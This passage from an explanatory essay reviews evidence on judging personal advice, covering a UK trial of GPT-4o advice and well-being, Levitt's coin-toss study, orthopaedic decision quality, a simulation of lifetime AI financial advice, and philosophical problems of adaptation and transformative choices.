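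The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest trial of this kind described here. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of British adults. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group of one in nine talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants answered a second survey.

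In the groups that discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions about their hobbies. The stakes of the advice made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. Even among those who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies, after adjusting for starting scores. By the second survey the difference was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage over discussing hobbies was probably small. By then, between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse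 symptoms of anxiety or depression.

Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether advice is better than no conversation. Luettgau and colleagues think that chatting about hobbies briefly improved the control group's well-being, which would make it harder for the advice group to do better at first. That doesn't explain the later result, since by then well-being in both groups had returned roughly to where it started.

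People who followed the personal advice had gained 0.11 more by the second survey than those who ignored it, but the quality of the advice can't be the main reason. The gap was larger, at 0.17, between people who followed suggestions about their hobbies and those who didn't. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later. Some participants may also have thought the researchers hoped they would follow the advice, and so reported that they had.

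One comparison avoids this problem because the trial randomly assigned whether the chatbot received the participant's details and survey answers. Without this information, 73.6% of participants followed the advice; with it, 77.7% did, and well-being at the second survey was 0.05 higher. For the extra followers to account for all of that difference, each would have had to gain about 1.2 points, roughly eleven times the gap between followers and non-followers. Either the personal information also helped in some other way, or part of the difference was due to chance. Even when the chatbot had this information, its advice did no better than a conversation about hobbies.

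The trial also screened every reply for harmful advice before the participant saw it. Clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors wrote the rubrics for harm and rated about 6,700 examples from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these ratings to do the screening. The model classified examples as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks. Agreement among the experts was low, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35, and the researchers dropped the ratings of the least consistent experts and removed the most disputed examples. The figure also leaves out examples in the middle of the scale. When the model had to give the exact rating, it was right 70% of the time.

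During the trial, the model blocked replies it classified as harmful and had GPT-4o write new ones. The researchers later reviewed the blocked replies and judged that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful and that 22 people would have seen at least one. These figures leave out harmful replies that the model missed and advice that was safe but wrong, such as telling someone to stay in a job they would be happier leaving.

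Two to three weeks is enough time to start exercising or have a difficult conversation, but rarely enough to change career. People who took good advice about a big decision might still have been in the unpleasant part, working out their notice or recovering from an operation. The trial is strong evidence that one conversation with a 2024 model doesn't quickly improve well-being, but it can't rule out larger effects a year later for the few people whose decisions changed.

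### The coin-toss study

The British researchers randomised the conversation, but people still chose what to do afterwards. The economist Steven Levitt randomised something closer to the decision. In 2013 he opened a website where people who couldn't make up their minds picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", answered a short survey and let a virtual coin decide. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship, and surveyed people again after two and six months.

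Surprisingly many people followed the coin toss. If it had had no influence, about half would have matched it by chance. In the working paper, Levitt (2016) reports that 63% had followed the toss after two months, or 56% for decisions that independent raters considered important. For important decisions, heads therefore made a change about 12 percentage points more likely than tails did.

In Levitt's coin-toss study, people whose toss favored an important change were happier on average after six months than those whose toss favored no change. They were also more likely to say they had chosen correctly. Standard economic theory predicts no difference, because someone who is truly undecided should expect to be about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes.

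To find the effect of the change itself, an analyst has to allow for everyone who ignored the coin:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose the heads group is 0.1 points happier on a ten-point scale and 12 percentage points more likely to have made the change. The estimated effect of changing is then 0.1 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.8 points. Dividing by 0.12 also makes any bias in the happiness scores about eight times larger.

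Several things could bias these results. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, about 36 for every 100 tosses. If people who had obeyed the coin and regretted it were less willing to answer, the heads group would look happier than it was. The formula also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision, but someone who got heads and stayed in a bad job might feel worse for having ignored the coin. Visitors were also not typical of the general population, since they came mainly through podcasts, blogs and news articles. Levitt examined the possible biases and thought the coin's influence on decisions was probably overstated, but he saw less reason to suspect a strong bias in the effect on happiness.

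The last survey came six months after the coin toss, which is also a short time for judging some decisions. The website had 415 tosses about whether to have a child, and hardly anyone who decided to try because of the coin could have become a parent by then.

The main difficulty this study raises for scoring advice is that a coin contains no information about the person. In a publisher's release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt's rule of thumb for people who can't decide is to "choose the action that represents a change". If he is right, a system that told every undecided person to make the change would score well on later happiness without asking them anything. An evaluator should therefore compare an adviser with that rule as well as with no advice.

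The rule is also a bad one for the lorry driver. None of the decisions on the website was about having an operation. Someone who leaves a job can usually find another, but glare from an operation may be permanent.

### Good decisions and later health

If people who make good decisions also tend to have good outcomes, the questionnaires used for decision aids could replace years of follow-up. Sepucha, Atlas and colleagues looked for this link in patients with worn knees or hips or with back problems in *Informed, Patient-Centered Decisions Associated with Better Health Outcomes in Orthopedics* (2018). They surveyed 652 patients a week after a specialist visit, and 551 of them again at six months. They counted decisions as informed and patient-centred much as the Danish trial did, except that a knowledge score of exactly 60% was enough, according to the conference abstract *Shared Decision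 Making in Orthopedic Care Enhances Health Outcomes*.

Only 37% of patients made such a decision, but they were in better health afterwards. Their scores on condition-specific measures were about 4 points better for knees and hips and 6 points better for backs. In an earlier conference report, covered by HCPLive, 5% of patients who had decided well had regrets, compared with 15% of the rest.

Nobody randomised these patients to decide well or badly, so the difference could have other causes. Education may help people both to pass a knowledge test and to recover. The treatments could also explain the difference. Suppose surgery improves knee scores by 20 points more than other treatments do, and 20 percentage points more of the well-informed patients have surgery. The well-informed group would then score 4 points higher even if knowing the facts had no effect. Researchers can adjust only for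 differences they have measured. The sample was also narrow, with 92% of the patients white and nearly two thirds college graduates, according to AJMC, a healthcare news outlet.

The trials of decision aids don't settle whether good decisions lead to better health. The aids produced more good decisions without any clear improvement in health, but the trials could easily have missed an improvement of the size that Sepucha and colleagues' figures imply. If a good decision raises a patient's knee score by 4 points, an aid that raises the share of good decisions from 30% to 53% would raise the average score by about one point. If scores typically vary by 20 points, that is an effect size of 0.05, and detecting it would take 6,400 patients per group. It would therefore be premature to use a good score on the questionnaires as a substitute for measuring later health.

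### A simulated lifetime of financial advice

Money is one area where an evaluator can look decades ahead without waiting. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated people who followed an AI's advice every year from age 22 until they died, at 90 at the latest. The method has four parts:

1. About 1,000 American adults wrote messages describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest.
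2. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a message by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to fit.
3. A smaller model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The simulation drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the next year began from the result.

Following the advice would have left most people better prepared than they are now. In every age group, more than a fifth of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. A third of the respondents held no shares. Almost everyone in the simulation held some, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced the proportion they held in shares as they got older. The simulated people's saving and investing agrees with the broad recommendations of economic theory.

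The advice matches the economists' model less closely in the details. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice had them cut their spending by a similar proportion even though they had savings. In the model, spending barely falls. In retirement, over 98% of the recommended withdrawals were at or below the familiar 4% rule of thumb, so people drew down their savings more slowly than in the model.

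Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated how patient someone would have to be for the advice to make sense. They measured this with the discount factor, the value of spending next year compared with spending this year, which is normally a little below 1. For GPT-5.2's advice it was 1.034, as if people would rather spend later even with nothing to gain by waiting. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed one of their own, the discount factor fell to 0.990, so part of the problem is what people write. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar advice to GPT-5.2.

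The wording of the messages also changed how rich the simulated people became. Messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than messages from those who had. Women's messages led to $60,000 less than men's, mainly because the model recommended fewer shares. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. Together, a woman's message and a female label lowered the recommended proportion in diversified shares by 1.5 percentage points in one year. About two thirds of this drop came from the content and a third from the label. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) notes that the label's effect could reflect a reasonable guess about women's circumstances or a bias learned in training.

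No user could have noticed this difference of 1.5 percentage points, because the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 points when the researchers sent the same message five times. The researchers could detect it because they averaged thousands of simulated years. They could also compare groups fairly because every group faced the same job losses and market crashes, and a simulated person, unlike a real one, can live through both options.

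This method requires the researchers to specify the world in advance, including what counts as a good life. Wealth at 60 is easy to compare but is a poor score by itself, because an adviser could score highest by telling everyone to save half their pay and put it all into shares, however miserable or frightened that made them. If the women who wrote to the model dislike risk more than the men do, some of the missing $60,000 may result from advice that suits them. The results also assume that people follow the model's advice exactly, every year. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), de Silva says he wants to find out what people really do with the advice.

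Simulating the eye surgery a million times would only reproduce the averages already worked out for the two drivers. Simulation is most useful when many small decisions build on one another and researchers have good data on the chances involved, and few career or relationship decisions meet both conditions.

### Which outcome to count

Researchers running a trial with real people also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Suppose a driver has the operation, sees perfectly by day and gets faint halos around lights at night. Judged by an eye test, the operation would probably be a success. A well-being questionnaire might show no change, or a large drop because the driver's marriage ended that year. The driver's score on the Decision Regret Scale might depend on whether a colleague had the same operation and got no halos.

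A narrow measure makes an effect much easier to detect. If surgery improves a score for daily trouble with eyesight by 0.5 standard deviations but general well-being by only 0.05, a trial needs 64 people per group to detect the first effect and 6,400 to detect the second. But a narrow measure can miss harm elsewhere, such as when a driver sees well but has given up night shifts and can no longer pay the rent.

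A good compromise would be to ask people, before they get any advice, what they hope will be different in a year and how much each thing matters. One person might care most about night driving and another about playing football without glasses. The evaluator would then score each person's results against their own list and check general well-being for unexpected harm. The Cochrane reviewers looked for something close to this in trials of decision aids and didn't find it.

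### When tastes adapt

Even a personal list can go out of date, because people get used to things. Patients often rate life with a health condition as better than healthy people imagine. Suppose the cautious driver has the operation anyway and gets lasting glare. Before the operation, the driver would have paid $400,000 to avoid that outcome, but five years later the figure is $100,000. Since the flip point was $200,000, the operation was a mistake by the earlier figure but a reasonable risk by the later one.

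Which figure to use depends on why it fell. If the driver overestimated how bad glare would be, the later figure is better informed, and the system should have described glare more accurately. The driver may instead have found ways to cope, such as taking different routes, which is a real reduction in harm that the system should have predicted. But if the driver has just stopped expecting to enjoy driving at night, the lower figure reflects a loss, and using it would make the advice look better because the person had given up.

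People also adapt to improvements. If the pleasure of being rid of glasses fades so quickly that it is worth only half of what the bolder driver would have paid, surgery loses its advantage. The driver would be most enthusiastic in a survey taken a month after the operation, so an evaluator should ask several times.

### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change people more deeply than this. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such choices don't fit the usual account of a rational decision, in which a person imagines how good each option would be for them and picks the best. Her main example is having a first child. People can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one, so they can't put a value on it beforehand. Having the child may also change what they care about most, and then it isn't clear whether they should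 decide by their current values or their later ones.

They could ask other parents or look at surveys of how satisfied parents are. Paul objects that an average doesn't tell people how they themselves would respond, and that relying on it leaves their own view of their life out of one of its biggest decisions. This seems too strict as an objection to using evidence, since people accept averages about operations they have never had. But evidence can't settle which set of values should count.

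Later ratings can favor a choice that goes against the person's present values. Suppose someone who doesn't want children rates their future life at 70 out of 100 without a child and 40 with one. If they have a child anyway, they will come to love being a parent and rate their life at 80. By their present values, having a child is worse by 30 points. An evaluator who surveyed them in ten years would find a rating of 80 if they had the child and 70 if they hadn't, and would conclude that they should have had one.

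Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should give some weight to the values they have at different times. If present values get a weight of *w* and later ones get the rest, the advantage of having a child in this example is:

−30*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 40*w*

Having the child scores higher only if present values get less than a quarter of the weight. A survey in ten years gives them no weight, while values concordance, measured at the time of the choice, gives them full weight. Paul instead thinks people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Later satisfaction is a poor test of that, since someone can be glad to have found out and still be less happy.

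Eye surgery is unlikely to change what anyone cares about most, and people can find out much of what it would be like beforehand. A driver who wears contact lenses for a month learns what life without glasses is worth to them, and can give a better answer to (e) before doing anything permanent. Someone thinking of leaving teaching can spend a week of the holidays working in the job they are considering. Nobody can try out becoming a parent in this way, although looking after a friend's baby for a weekend would give some idea of the tiredness.
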